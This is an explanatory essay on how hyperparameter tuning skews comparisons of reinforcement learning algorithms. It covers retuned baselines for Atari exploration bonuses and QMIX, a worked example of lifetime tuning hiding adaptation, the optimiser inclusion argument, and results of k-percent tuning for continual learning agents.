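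The bonuses kept their lead over ε-greedy on Montezuma's Revenge, where agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points and ε-greedy did poorly. The pseudo-count, an older bonus, matched the newer ones and reached 5,000 points. Every bonus also scored higher than its inventors had reported, mostly because their agents were built on weaker versions of DQN. A reader could therefore easily have credited a new bonus with a gain that came from Rainbow.

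Taïga and colleagues then used the same settings on other games considered hard to explore, and the ranking from Montezuma's Revenge didn't hold. On five of the six hard games, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy, though on one of these, Gravitar, ε-greedy beat the other methods by a wide margin. They also tested five games reserved for tuning in the Atari benchmark, four of them easy to explore. The pseudo-count did worse than ε-greedy on all of these except Seaquest, and the two newer bonuses only matched ε-greedy.

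The losses on easy games partly reflect tuning, because Taïga and colleagues chose β for a game where the bonus is essential. With β close to zero, the agent would have behaved almost like plain ε-greedy, so a separate search on each easy game should have recovered most of the loss. The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged random network distillation, one of the newer bonuses, because it left out other techniques that had contributed to that method's published results.

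According to Patterson and colleagues' summary, a 2020 follow-up by Taïga's team found that simple ε-greedy agents did better than count-based ones over the whole Atari suite. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) included all 57 games and had results more favourable to the bonuses, which often did better on the hard games but significantly worse on the rest. It compared them with a new form of ε-greedy in which a random action can last for several steps, so this test was also run by inventors with a stake in the result. The original claim seems to reduce to a real advantage on Montezuma's Revenge and perhaps some similar games, with lower scores elsewhere if the settings stay the same.

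### QMIX and its successors

QMIX (2018) trains a team of agents that share one reward. Each agent has a network that estimates the value of its own actions, and a mixing network combines these estimates into one value for the team. Under the monotonicity constraint, the team's value can't fall when one agent's estimate rises and the others stay the same. The team's value is therefore highest when each agent picks the action with its highest estimate. However, the constraint prevents QMIX from representing some tasks in which an action is rewarded only if a teammate makes the matching choice.

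Several later algorithms loosened the constraint, and their inventors reported that they beat QMIX on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from a strategy game. Hu, Harding and colleagues read the code behind these results for *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and found that the implementations differed in many ways besides the constraint. The newer algorithms QPLEX and DOP beat QMIX in two published papers, but both lost to it in a third.

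Hu and colleagues first tuned QMIX separately for each battle. The hyperparameters they tuned included the optimiser, the sizes of the network and the replay buffer, the length of the exploration period, and λ, which controls how far learning targets rely on rewards actually received. The table gives median win rates on the five hardest battles. Letters in the battle names stand for unit types, so "6h v 8z" is six units against eight.

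| Battle | QMIX before tuning | QMIX tuned for the battle |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0% | 100% |
| 6h v 8z | 0% | 93% |
| 3s5z v 3s6z | 3% | 93% |
| 27m v 30m | 56% | 100% |
| MMM2 | 98% | 100% |

Some of these gains depended on choosing a setting within a narrow range. Lengthening the exploration period from 100,000 steps to 500,000 raised the win rate on 6h v 8z by 38 points, but learning collapsed at a million steps. A team that tried only 100,000 and a million steps would have concluded that QMIX can't win this battle.

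An untuned rival would lose badly to this QMIX, so Hu and colleagues tuned the other algorithms too. For the algorithms in the next table, the listed hyperparameter values combine into 576 settings. The researchers searched on two battles, 5m v 6m and 3s5z v 3s6z, and used the settings they found on the other battles, except that 6h v 8z got a longer exploration period. The averages cover nine battles and, for every algorithm except Qatten, a game in which the agents chase prey.

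| Algorithm | Average score | 3s5z v 3s6z | 6h v 8z |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 94.9% | 75% | 84% |
| Qatten | 92.7% | 62% | 82% |
| QPLEX | 92.5% | 68% | 78% |
| VDN | 91.2% | 43% | 87% |
| WQMIX | 90.5% | 56% | 75% |

The successors no longer had a lead. Hu and colleagues also conclude that QMIX is better than all its variants and that the constraint helps, but the evidence for this is weaker. On the other seven battles, the five algorithms finished within five points of each other. QMIX came first largely because of 3s5z v 3s6z, one of the two battles used in the search, and each result is based on only five runs.

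Hu and colleagues also tried to make the networks similar in size. They cut QPLEX's mixing network to about a third of its original size. For LICA, an algorithm without the constraint, they cut the network that judges actions by a factor of 76, and LICA then averaged 29.2%. Matching sizes is one reasonable way to make a comparison fair, but it may disadvantage an algorithm designed around a large network. Their evidence for the constraint is stronger where they compared the same algorithm with and without it. The constraint improved learning in two cases, one of them an algorithm of their own.

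QMIX was once the new method. Its inventors' paper, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reported a clear improvement over VDN, an older algorithm that adds up the agents' estimates. They had put some work into that baseline, including tests with larger networks. After the search by Hu and colleagues, VDN trailed QMIX by less than four points on average.

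QMIX's inventors also created the StarCraft benchmark. The teams that compared their algorithms with QMIX there were following the advice to test a baseline where its inventors did well, yet the version they compared against won no games in two of the battles. This advice protects against careless tuning, but not against a baseline that its own inventors left half-tuned. Inventors may stop tuning once their algorithm is ahead, and they can't use improvements that nobody has tried yet.

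### The same search for ten algorithms

We cannot estimate from these four cases what share of published leads would disappear with retuning, because the cases are not a representative sample. Researchers retuned the baselines because they doubted a lead, and a retuning that confirmed the published result would have made a less interesting paper. Some of these researchers also favoured one side. Van Hasselt's team had predicted that Rainbow would win, and Hu and colleagues introduced an algorithm that used the constraint they were defending.

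The study of 160,000 training runs by Omi and colleagues is less open to this objection because it didn't single out a disputed result and used the same tuning procedure for ten popular algorithms that learn from recorded data. Five algorithms ran on 114 datasets and the other five on the 57 datasets with continuous actions. Each search began with random settings and then favoured values close to those that had worked. Each algorithm averaged about 150 to 200 runs per dataset, so the tuning effort was similar but not exactly equal.

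To see what tuning changed, Omi and colleagues also ran several algorithms from their inventors' code on 49 of the datasets. They followed the inventors' tuning advice where it existed and otherwise took the published settings for the most similar dataset, much as a team in need of a baseline would. The tuned versions scored substantially higher, and the order changed. IQL overtook BCQ on both of the summary measures they used. (Both algorithms learn the value of actions while avoiding ones that the recordings don't support.)

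Behaviour cloning, the simplest method in the study, trains an agent to copy recorded actions. Earlier comparisons often placed it near the bottom, but after tuning it also rose to around the middle for continuous actions. On Atari, a version that copies only the better recordings came first and plain copying came second. Simple methods are natural baselines, so routinely under-tuning them would exaggerate the lead of many new algorithms.

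Even after tuning, CQL, which deliberately keeps its value estimates low for unfamiliar actions, came last for continuous actions and third on Atari. Omi and colleagues suspected their own implementation, so they ran the original code, but it performed about as well as their tuned version. They also checked whether the best settings clustered at the edges of the search ranges, which would suggest that better values lay outside. They found almost no such clustering across the algorithms, though CQL showed more of it than the others. A wider search might help CQL a little, but its low rank doesn't seem to come from too little tuning.

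The number of settings tried also affected the ranking. For continuous actions, most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the order of the algorithms took longer to settle. A team that stops tuning when its scores level off may therefore have good settings for every algorithm and still rank them wrongly. On the Atari datasets, the order became fairly stable after 10 to 25 settings, while the best scores kept rising.

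Omi and colleagues also measured how the choice of environments contributes to the designer's curse, separately from hyperparameters. They drew 2,000 random subsets of the continuous-action datasets at each of four sizes and checked which algorithm won. The winner differed from the winner on the full set 25% of the time with 10 datasets and 15% of the time with 20. They also searched for and found subsets of 10 or 12 datasets in which ACT, Decision Transformer or BCQ came first by a clear margin. Subsets of this size are not unusual, since the original Decision Transformer paper used 12 combinations of environment and dataset for its continuous-control tests. Every algorithm had already received the same thorough hyperparameter search, so a team could tune all its baselines carefully and still produce a false lead by keeping only the environments where its own algorithm does well.

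## How can thorough tuning make different algorithms look alike?

In the last section's examples, retuning the baselines mostly shrank leads that came from uneven tuning effort. Thorough tuning can also shrink a lead that would matter to anyone who can't tune as thoroughly. For example, Mesbahi and colleagues (2025) found that newer continual-learning agents beat standard DQN and SAC when tuning was limited to a fraction of the lifetime, but tuning over the full lifetime removed their lead.

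### A search over learners

An algorithm's name refers to a family of learners, one for each hyperparameter setting. Mesbahi and colleagues describe DQN's family as ranging from very slow learners to fast ones, and a designer who picks a setting fixes her agent's learning speed for the rest of its life.

Suppose a designer compares an algorithm that adjusts its own learning rate as conditions change with one that keeps the rate she sets. She tunes both over a full lifetime and reports only the best result for each. If some fixed rate happens to suit the test, a thorough search will find it, and the two best scores will be about the same.

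The adaptive algorithm found a suitable speed within a single lifetime, using only the data it had received so far. For the other algorithm, the designer ran every candidate speed through all the changes in the environment and kept the one that performed best, so the adaptation came from her search. Because the published learning curves leave out this search, the two agents appear to cope equally well.

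### A worked example

A constructed example small enough to solve exactly shows how large this effect can be. A learner has to track a number that drifts. At each step the number moves by a random amount with mean zero and variance q, the drift variance. The learner then gets a reading, which is the number plus random noise with variance 1, and updates its estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (reading − old estimate)

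The step size a is the only hyperparameter. With a = 1, the learner repeats the latest reading. With a close to 0, it averages over many readings, which cancels the noise but makes the learner slow to follow the number.

Let E be the expected squared error just after an update. The next drift raises it to E + q. The next update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a and lets in a share a of the reading's noise, so the new squared error is (1 − a)²(E + q) + a². Once the learner has settled down, the new error equals the old one, and solving for E gives

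E = ((1 − a)²q + a²) / (a(2 − a))

The term with q is the cost of lagging behind, and the other term is the cost of following noise. The step size that minimises the sum is

a = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) use the same formula for the same problem in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* and credit it to Richard Sutton's 1981 work. When the noise variance is 1, the lowest possible error equals the best step size. Both are about 0.095 for a slow drift (q = 0.01) and about 0.618 for a fast drift (q = 1).

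Now suppose the drift variance is 0.01 for the first 1% of a learner's life and 1 after that. A designer tunes one learner's constant step size on the whole life and a second learner's on the first 1% only. A third, ideal learner always uses the best step size for the current drift.

| Learner | Step size | Error in first 1% | Error in remaining 99% | Lifetime error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, tuned on whole life | 0.62 | 0.447 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
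| Ideal adaptive | 0.095, then 0.618 | 0.095 | 0.618 | 0.613 |
| Constant, tuned on first 1% | 0.095 | 0.095 | 4.57 | 4.5 |

After lifetime tuning, the constant learner's average error is only about half a percent above the ideal learner's, a gap too small to detect in most experiments. Its error is nearly five times the ideal learner's during the calm opening, but the opening is too short to affect the average much.

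When the designer sees only the first 1% of the lifetime, she picks the best step size for slow drift. The drift then speeds up, and her learner falls far behind. Its lifetime error is 4.5, whereas repeating the latest reading would give an error of 1. The ideal learner's error is still 0.613, because it has no step size for her to choose.

These figures apply the settled error from the first step of each period, although a real learner needs time to recover from a poor first guess and again after the drift changes. This makes little difference over a long lifetime, because even at the slow step size of 0.095, the squared error from a bad first guess falls to a hundredth of its size in about 23 steps. The ideal adaptive learner also detects the change at once, while a real one would need time to do so.

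The near-tie depends on the drift being fast for almost the whole life. If it were slow for half of the life and fast for the other half, the best constant step size would be about 0.50. The constant learner's lifetime error would then be 0.502, 41% higher than the ideal learner's 0.357, because no single step size suits both halves. Lifetime tuning therefore hides a difference only where one fixed setting is good enough for nearly all of the test.

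### An adaptive learner that exists

Degris and colleagues tested a real adaptive algorithm, IDBD (incremental delta-bar-delta), which Sutton published in 1992, on a version of the drifting-number problem. IDBD keeps a separate step size for each weight. It raises the step size when recent corrections keep pushing the weight in the same direction, which suggests the learner is lagging, and lowers it when the corrections alternate in direction.

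In their version, the standard deviation of the drift changed every 50,000 steps to a random value between 0 and 3. By the formula above, the best step size could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.91. Over a million steps, IDBD followed this moving optimum closely. Ordinary gradient descent couldn't, because its step size was constant. RMSProp, a common optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, moved its step size the wrong way, because faster drift produced larger errors and RMSProp responded to larger errors with smaller steps.

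A second problem shows how much knowledge a designer may have to supply before a simpler learner can match a more complex one. The task was to predict a number from 20 inputs, 15 of which never mattered. The correct weights of the other five flipped between −1 and +1 from time to time. Degris and colleagues tried a range of step sizes for ordinary gradient descent and for Adam over runs of 200,000 steps, and IDBD still beat the best of them. A single step size for all the weights was either too large for the useless inputs or too small for the others. They also built an "oracle" version of gradient descent that fixed the 15 useless weights at zero, and searched for the best step size for the other five. IDBD performed about as well as this oracle.

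IDBD depends more on its designer than the ideal learner in the table does, because it has its own hyperparameter, which controls how fast the step sizes change. When Degris and colleagues made the correct weights ten times smaller or ten times larger, the best value of this hyperparameter shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for ordinary gradient descent did not change. IDBD could therefore perform very badly if it were tuned on an early period and then given data on a different scale.

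Tuning on a short opening can also go wrong when the problem stays the same throughout. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) analysed a noisy loss surface that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Lowering the learning rate quickly reduces the jitter along the steep directions, which improves the score at once, but it greatly slows progress along the shallow ones. In their tests on neural networks, automatic methods that judged learning rates over 100 steps chose values too small by orders of magnitude. In the DQN experiments by Mesbahi and colleagues, by contrast, short tuning mostly favoured learning rates that were too large. A designer therefore can't correct for a short tuning period by always raising or always lowering the learning rate.

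### The inclusion argument

Researchers comparing optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a network's weights, met a version of this problem some years earlier. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, say that one optimiser includes another if, with suitable hyperparameter values, it can copy the other's updates as closely as desired. Momentum, which adds part of the previous update to the current one, includes plain gradient descent because that part can be set to zero.

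Adam can also reproduce momentum, though less obviously. It divides each weight's update by a measure of that weight's recent gradients plus a constant, ε, which is usually small. If ε is set very large, the divisor is nearly the same for every weight. Raising the learning rate to compensate then makes the update almost identical to momentum's.

If algorithm A includes algorithm B as a special case, a complete search over A's settings also covers B's, so A's best score can't be lower than B's on any measure the search optimises. Yet a well-known 2017 comparison by Wilson and colleagues found Adam worse than plain gradient descent on every task. Choi and colleagues reran one of those tasks with the original code and got the same ranking when they tuned only the initial learning rate. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimisers reached nearly the same test error. The usual default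 for ε is 0.00000001, but one of their best results, with a relative of Adam, used an ε of 9,475.

The argument also applies to continual learning. IDBD with its adaptation switched off is ordinary gradient descent, and a mitigation that penalises large weights is the same as the baseline when the penalty strength is zero. If the search includes zero, the fully tuned mitigation can't do worse than the baseline, except through noise, and a tie has at least two possible explanations. The penalty may not have helped in that test, so the search set it to zero, or a well-chosen learning rate may have worked just as well as the penalty. The chosen penalty strength can help distinguish between these explanations, so it is worth publishing alongside the scores.

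When both are thoroughly tuned, an optimiser that includes another as a special case can't do worse than it, but may do better. In the same study, the choice of optimiser hardly mattered for one small image classifier, but for a language model, fully tuned Adam reached the target error in 60% of the steps that momentum needed.

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, are another early case. A GAN trains one network to produce images and a second to tell them from real ones, and by 2017 researchers had proposed many variants. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tried 100 random settings for each of seven variants on every dataset, then reran each variant's best setting with 50 seeds. They concluded that most variants reach similar scores with enough search, and that a "bad" variant with a large search budget can beat a "good" one with a small budget.

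"Similar" seems generous for some of Lucic and colleagues' results. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where lower scores are better, the best variant, WGAN GP, scored 30 and the worst scored 66. But WGAN GP was the worst of the seven variants on handwritten digits. These results are better evidence that no variant was consistently ahead than that all were equal. The variants also differed when Lucic and colleagues chose narrow ranges of hyperparameter values on one dataset and used them on the others. One variant's ranges carried over well, while another variant was more sensitive to the change.

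In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimisers for language models, including AdamW, the standard version of Adam for this work. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a speedup as inventors had claimed for many of its rivals. After full tuning, the optimisers that scale each weight's update separately performed similarly. Those that multiply the gradients by whole matrices were still about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models with up to 520 million weights, and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, where Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings from smaller models. Thorough tuning therefore doesn't remove every difference between algorithms, and some of the differences it does remove existed only because the baseline was badly tuned.

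### Three kinds of tie

When two algorithms tie after lifetime tuning, the tuning may have hidden a difference between them, as in the drifting-number example. They may also have hit a score ceiling, where both get the top score and the test can't show which is better. Or they may be equally good for the purpose at hand, however the designer chose the settings.

Agents may reach a score ceiling in the small environments that researchers use for continual reinforcement learning. In a game of catching falling balls, a perfect agent scores 1 and a random one scores 0.2. An agent set to take a tenth of its actions at random may have a ceiling below 1, since some of those actions will make it miss a ball. The top score is also 1 in Cart-pole, which rewards an agent for balancing a pole on a moving cart. If two agents both score 0.97, their tie is weak evidence of how they would compare in a harder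 game.

To check for a ceiling, an experimenter can make the task harder, for example with faster balls or a smaller paddle, and fully retune both algorithms. If a gap opens, the original task was too easy to show it. Lucic and colleagues note that their own results may have this problem, since larger and more complex images might separate the GANs more clearly.

An experimenter can check for a hidden difference by keeping the task the same and limiting the designer's access to it, for instance by choosing every setting using only the start of the run. In the worked example, this increases the gap between the algorithms from half a percent to a factor of seven.

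| Cause of the tie | Harder task, both retuned in full | Same task, settings chosen from its opening |
|---|---|---|
| Score ceiling | A gap opens | The tie holds if most good early settings still reach the top |
| Hidden difference | The tie may hold | A gap opens |
| True equality | The tie holds | The tie holds |

The causes of a tie can overlap. In the worked example, the lifetime-tuned learner is also within half a percent of the best achievable error, so no other learner could do much better. Algorithms can also appear tied because there is too little data. With five seeds per algorithm, the confidence interval for the difference may include both zero and a gap large enough to matter. Supporting a claim of equality requires an interval narrow enough to exclude any gap a user would care about, and the claim then covers only the tasks and conditions tested.

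A gap that appears under restricted tuning also needs careful interpretation. Short runs give noisy scores, so one algorithm may have ended up with a poor setting by chance. Alternatively, it may suffer more from the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues describe. Repeating the selection with different seeds reduces the effect of chance, and the timing of the gap can help identify other causes. In the worked example, the two learners perform identically until the drift changes and separate immediately afterwards, which points to adaptation as the cause. A gap that grows steadily in an unchanging environment would suggest another cause, such as a poor learning rate or a gradual loss of plasticity.

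Restricting the data a designer can tune on can also narrow the gap between algorithms. When Cha and Cho tuned and scored their classifiers on the same sequence of tasks, newer methods generally did better than older ones, as in published results. But the newest methods fell short the most on unseen data, which suggests that the usual procedure had exaggerated progress rather than hidden it.

Checking for hidden differences may take few new runs. A lifetime search already runs every hyperparameter setting for the full lifetime, so a researcher who has saved the learning curves can rank the settings by performance in the first 1% of steps and look up how the best one did over the whole lifetime. The researcher then needs to rerun only each algorithm's best early setting on fresh seeds. This works as long as no hyperparameter depends on the planned length of the run, such as a learning rate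 that shrinks to zero at the final step.

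## What happened when tuning was limited to the start of an agent's life?

Mesbahi and colleagues turned the idea of judging settings by their early performance into an evaluation method, k-percent tuning, and tested it on DQN and SAC in four environments. The standard agents learned fast at first, then performed badly for most of their lives. Most mitigations outperformed the standard agents, but the best one varied by environment.

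The work went through several versions. In April 2024, *Tuning for the Unknown* (Mesbahi, Mastikhina and colleagues, 2024) suggested that unsuitable evaluation methods had held back progress on agents that learn throughout their lives. In May, *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* described the experiments in detail, and Mesbahi extended it into a master's thesis of the same title. The 2024 versions focused on the failure of the standard agents. Mesbahi and colleagues (2025) began instead with the result that, under lifetime tuning, "all algorithms equally succeed".

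### The procedure

In k-percent tuning, the designer of an agent that will run for n steps tests every hyperparameter setting for only k% of those steps, rounded down to a whole number, and picks one setting based on the results. She then runs new agents with that setting for all n steps, without changing any hyperparameter. With a lifetime of 10 million steps and k = 1, she tests each setting for 100,000 steps, so only the first 1% of the reported run repeats conditions she saw while tuning.

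The restriction applies to the designer and not to the agent, which makes no use of the length of its run in any case.

They compared three rules for picking the setting. One takes the highest average over the whole tuning window, which is the same as the largest area under the learning curve. Another takes the highest average over the last tenth of the window and so ignores a slow start. The best-worst rule compares settings by their least successful seed, which guards against settings that work only some of the time. The three rules can disagree, as they do in this invented example:

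| Setting | Average over the window | Average over the last tenth | Worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fast but erratic | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| B, slow but still improving | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C, steady | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

A designer who chooses by the area under the curve picks A, one who chooses by performance over the last tenth of the window picks B, and one who uses the best-worst rule picks C. In some tests, Mesbahi and colleagues also used a combined rule, which compares how each setting's worst seed performs over the last tenth of the window.

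### Four environments

In non-stationary Catch, the game of falling balls from earlier sections, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of a board of 10 by 5 cells. At each step, a new ball has a one-in-ten chance of appearing. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a catch and -1 for a miss. Every 10,000 steps, the program swaps two randomly chosen entries of the agent's observation, so the agent has to relearn part of what it sees.

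Continuing Cart-pole has no such changes. The agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. If the pole tips more than 24 degrees, the agent earns nothing for that step and the pole returns to upright, but the agent's lifetime continues. In both games, DQN used a small network with two layers of 32 units each.

SAC controlled a simulated four-legged body for a million steps. It earned reward for walking during the first half and for running during the second, and the designer could tune only on walking.

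Jelly Bean World is an endless grid scattered with coloured items. The agent sees the 11-by-11 area of squares around it and moves one square at a time. Some items are always worth 0.1. Others are worth −1 or +2, and these values swap every 150,000 steps, so the agent has to start seeking items it had learned to avoid. Mesbahi and colleagues set k to 20 here so that the designer would see each arrangement of rewards once.

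| Environment | Agent | Lifetime (steps) | Tuning window (steps) | Periods seen in tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stationary Catch | DQN | 10 million | 100,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Continuing Cart-pole | DQN | 10 million | 100,000 | No changes at any time |
| Quadruped, walking then running | SAC | 1 million | 10,000, after 10,000 random steps | 1 of 2 |
| Jelly Bean World | DQN | 1.5 million | 300,000 | 2 of 10 |

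The comparison agents also differed. In Catch and Cart-pole, which have no well-known default settings, the comparison agent was a DQN tuned over its whole lifetime. For SAC, it was an agent using the published default settings for this family of simulated bodies. The SAC experiment therefore compares a short search with other people's earlier choices, which isn't quite the same as comparing it with lifetime tuning.

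### Fast starts and long declines

In Catch and Cart-pole, DQN with one-percent tuning collapsed after the 100,000 steps that the designer had seen, under all three selection rules. The best-worst rule did somewhat better than the other two in Catch, but all three did about equally badly in Cart-pole.

SAC tuned on the first one percent of its life learned to walk sooner than SAC with its default setting, but its performance then dropped, and it learned almost nothing about running. In Jelly Bean World, the DQN tuned on the first fifth of its life was also ahead early on but behind over its whole lifetime.

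The chosen hyperparameter values give some idea of what went wrong. These are the values for DQN in Catch:

| Hyperparameter | Lifetime tuning | 1%, whole window | 1%, last tenth | 1%, best-worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Exploration rate | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Initial buffer fill | 1,000 | 256 | 1,000 | 256 |
| Adam's β₂ | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

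The other three hyperparameters came out the same every time. The learning rate was ten times higher after one-percent tuning, whichever rule the designer used. It was also ten times higher in Jelly Bean World, where twenty-percent tuning gave 0.001 and the default was 0.0001. For SAC, the short search gave 0.001 and the default was 0.0003.

A short tuning window tends to favour high learning rates, because an agent with a low rate may still be improving when the window closes and so score badly even if it would have ended up higher. It probably also favours low exploration, because random moves reduce reward immediately, while the benefit of varied experience may come much later. In Cart-pole, one-percent tuning gave an exploration rate of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for lifetime tuning.

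The high learning rate is the most obvious candidate for the cause of the collapse in Catch, because it is the only value in the table that all three short searches share and lifetime tuning doesn't. But the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The setting chosen on the last tenth of the window differs from the lifetime-tuned setting in two values, the learning rate and the exploration rate. Testing two more settings, each changing only one of these values, would show which one causes the collapse. Both settings are already among the 960 combinations in the search.

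### Surprise and endurance

Mesbahi and colleagues motivate k-percent tuning with agents that must adapt to unpredictable changes, such as the controller of a water treatment plant. In two of the four environments, however, the collapse does not seem to come from a failure to cope with events the designer had not seen.

Cart-pole stays the same throughout the agent's life, yet an agent that balances the pole after 100,000 steps still gets worse over the next 9.9 million. Catch does change, but at a constant pace, and the tuning window contains ten changes of the same kind as those that follow. A setting that handled those ten has already worked on a fair sample of the later ones. In the last section's worked example, by contrast, the drift became a hundred times faster after tuning ended.

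So in these two games DQN seems to fail simply because it runs for a long time. Its network may gradually lose plasticity, or a high learning rate may make it likely that a bad stretch of updates eventually wrecks the policy. A window of 100,000 steps is too short to show either problem. This weakness still matters to engineers, because a controller that fails after three months of ordinary operation is no use in a plant, but better adaptation to new events might not fix it.

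Jelly Bean World is somewhere in between. During tuning, the designer sees both reward arrangements and one switch between them. The agent then has to keep adapting as the rewards switch at regular intervals. Only the quadruped test gives the agent a task that wasn't used in tuning, and its design has another problem.

By default, SAC's replay buffer holds the last million steps, which here is the agent's whole lifetime, but the largest buffer in the search held 10,000. The search also left out the default learning rate. Short tuning selected the largest buffer and batch sizes available, 10,000 and 512, so better values may well have lain outside the range. SAC's later failure to learn to run may be partly due to a buffer a hundred times smaller than usual, which even lifetime tuning over the same candidates couldn't have corrected. The evidence that short tuning leaves agents unprepared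 for new tasks is therefore weaker than the evidence that it leaves them unable to sustain their performance.

### Widening the window

Mesbahi and colleagues also varied k for DQN in Catch and Cart-pole, tuning on the first 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70 and 100% of the lifetime. Performance over the whole lifetime improved as the tuning window grew. The smallest window that gave good results depended on both the agent and the environment, so they don't recommend a single value of k.

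They ran the same sweep for the mitigations in Cart-pole. Layer normalisation and PT-DQN (a DQN with two networks) each did about equally well for every k. CReLU did poorly with small windows and well with large ones. Standard DQN also improved with larger windows, so the performance of these four algorithms became more similar as the window grew, as one would expect if lifetime tuning hides differences. The agents with penalties on their weights were less consistent across values of k, so the 2024 Cart-pole results are not quite as even as the phrase "all algorithms equally succeed" suggests.

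### How the mitigations did

Two of the six mitigations in the experiments are weight penalties. L2 regularisation penalises large weights. W0 regularisation penalises drift from the random starting weights, on the theory that a freshly initialised network learns quickly.

CReLU, short for concatenated ReLU, deals with dead units. An ordinary ReLU unit passes on positive signals and outputs zero for negative ones. A unit is dead when it outputs zero for every input, because it then contributes nothing and gets no updates. CReLU passes each signal through ReLU twice, once with its sign reversed, so one of the two copies is always active.

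PT-DQN estimates values by adding the outputs of a permanent network and a transient one. The transient network learns to correct the error that remains in the permanent network's estimate, and the algorithm resets it periodically. Before each reset, the permanent network trains on the transient network's predictions, which are its only training targets. The design is meant to let the transient network learn quickly while the permanent network retains lasting knowledge.

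The other two are layer normalisation, discussed earlier, and weight normalisation, which stores and updates the length and direction of the weights separately.

The table summarises the results, with a dash where Mesbahi and colleagues describe none.

| Mitigation | Catch (DQN, k = 1) | Cart-pole (DQN, k = 1) | Jelly Bean World (DQN, k = 20) | Quadruped (SAC, k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W0 regularisation | Good | Slower decline | Best | Worse than plain SAC |
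| L2 regularisation | Good | Slower decline | Better than DQN | Better than plain SAC |
| CReLU | Good | Good only with best-worst rule | Good, then collapsed after the third swap | Best single mitigation |
| PT-DQN | Good | Steadier than most | Better than DQN | – |
| Layer normalisation | Failed with two of the three rules | Best | Failed, at times below DQN | – |
| Weight normalisation | – | – | – | Least help after the switch |

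The result was clearest in Catch, where four of the five mitigations did well under every selection rule, even with the same short tuning window that ruined standard DQN. The fifth, layer normalisation, failed when the designer chose hyperparameters by performance over the whole window or its last tenth. Under the best-worst rule, it beat standard DQN but trailed the other mitigations slightly.

In Cart-pole, the order was nearly reversed. Layer normalisation did well under all three rules. The two weight penalties made the collapse less severe, but agents using them kept getting worse for the rest of their lives. PT-DQN finished higher than everything except layer normalisation.

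W0 regularisation had the most varied results. It helped most in Jelly Bean World, but on the quadruped it made SAC even worse. Holding the weights near their starting point could plausibly hinder an agent that needs to learn behaviour very different from its old behaviour, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. CReLU with weight normalisation was the strongest combination for SAC, though weight normalisation alone helped least once the task changed to running.

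Mesbahi and colleagues recommend PT-DQN and layer normalisation as more robust and therefore more desirable. Their results support this for PT-DQN, which performed the most consistently of the DQN mitigations. The evidence for layer normalisation comes mainly from Cart-pole.

The failure of layer normalisation in Jelly Bean World may also be weak evidence about layer normalisation itself. With one-percent tuning in the same environment, it started out fairly well, and it got worse when the designer could tune on 20%. If both searches covered the same candidates, the longer one passed over a better setting that the shorter one had selected. CReLU, by contrast, improved with more tuning data. Both results show how much an algorithm's performance depends on the one setting the search selects.

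To find out why some agents lasted longer, Mesbahi and colleagues measured six properties of the networks, including the share of dead units, the size of the weights and how far the weights had moved from their starting values. Agents whose weights had grown large or moved far tended to score lower. Agents with more non-zero gradients, meaning that more of the network was still receiving updates, mostly scored higher. These relations varied with the agent and the environment. The analysis left out standard DQN because it had largely failed, although that failure is what needs explaining.

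### Tolerance for a bad learning rate

Another possible explanation for the mitigations' success is that they simply make the agent less sensitive to a learning rate that is too high. Mesbahi and colleagues note that normalisation allows a network to train at higher learning rates, and offer this as a possible reason why weight normalisation helps SAC. This explanation would fit if short tuning goes wrong mostly by picking learning rates that are too high.

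Tolerance for a poor hyperparameter setting would still be worth having. A designer who sees the environment only briefly will make mistakes, and an agent that performs well despite them is a better agent to deploy. Mesbahi and colleagues say they want to encourage algorithms with fewer critically sensitive hyperparameters. But this tolerance is different from the ability to keep learning new things, and k-percent tuning gives a single score for both. Running each mitigation and standard DQN for the full lifetime at the same series of learning rates would help separate the two. A mitigation that still outperforms DQN at DQN's best learning rate is probably adding something beyond tolerance.

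The SAC experiment tests mainly for tolerance of a bad setting, because the mitigations seem to have used the setting that the short search picked for plain SAC, without being tuned separately. This is closer to a repair test, which starts with an agent that has a known bad setting and looks for changes that make it perform well anyway.

### A short view and a large bill

K-percent tuning limits how much of the agent's life the designer can observe, but not the total experience she uses. The DQN search in Catch had 960 settings, so running each for 1% of a lifetime takes 9.6 lifetimes of experience with a single seed. Mesbahi and colleagues used ten seeds for DQN, so choosing a setting took 96 lifetimes, or 960 million steps, for an agent that then lives for 10 million steps.

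The limit on tuning in the experiments is much looser than the one an engineer would face in the water treatment example that motivates them. Suppose the plant will run for a year and she gives each of 960 candidates 1% of that time, a little under four days. Trying them one after another would take 9.6 years. She would also need to return the plant to the same starting condition before each trial, which is possible only in a simulator.

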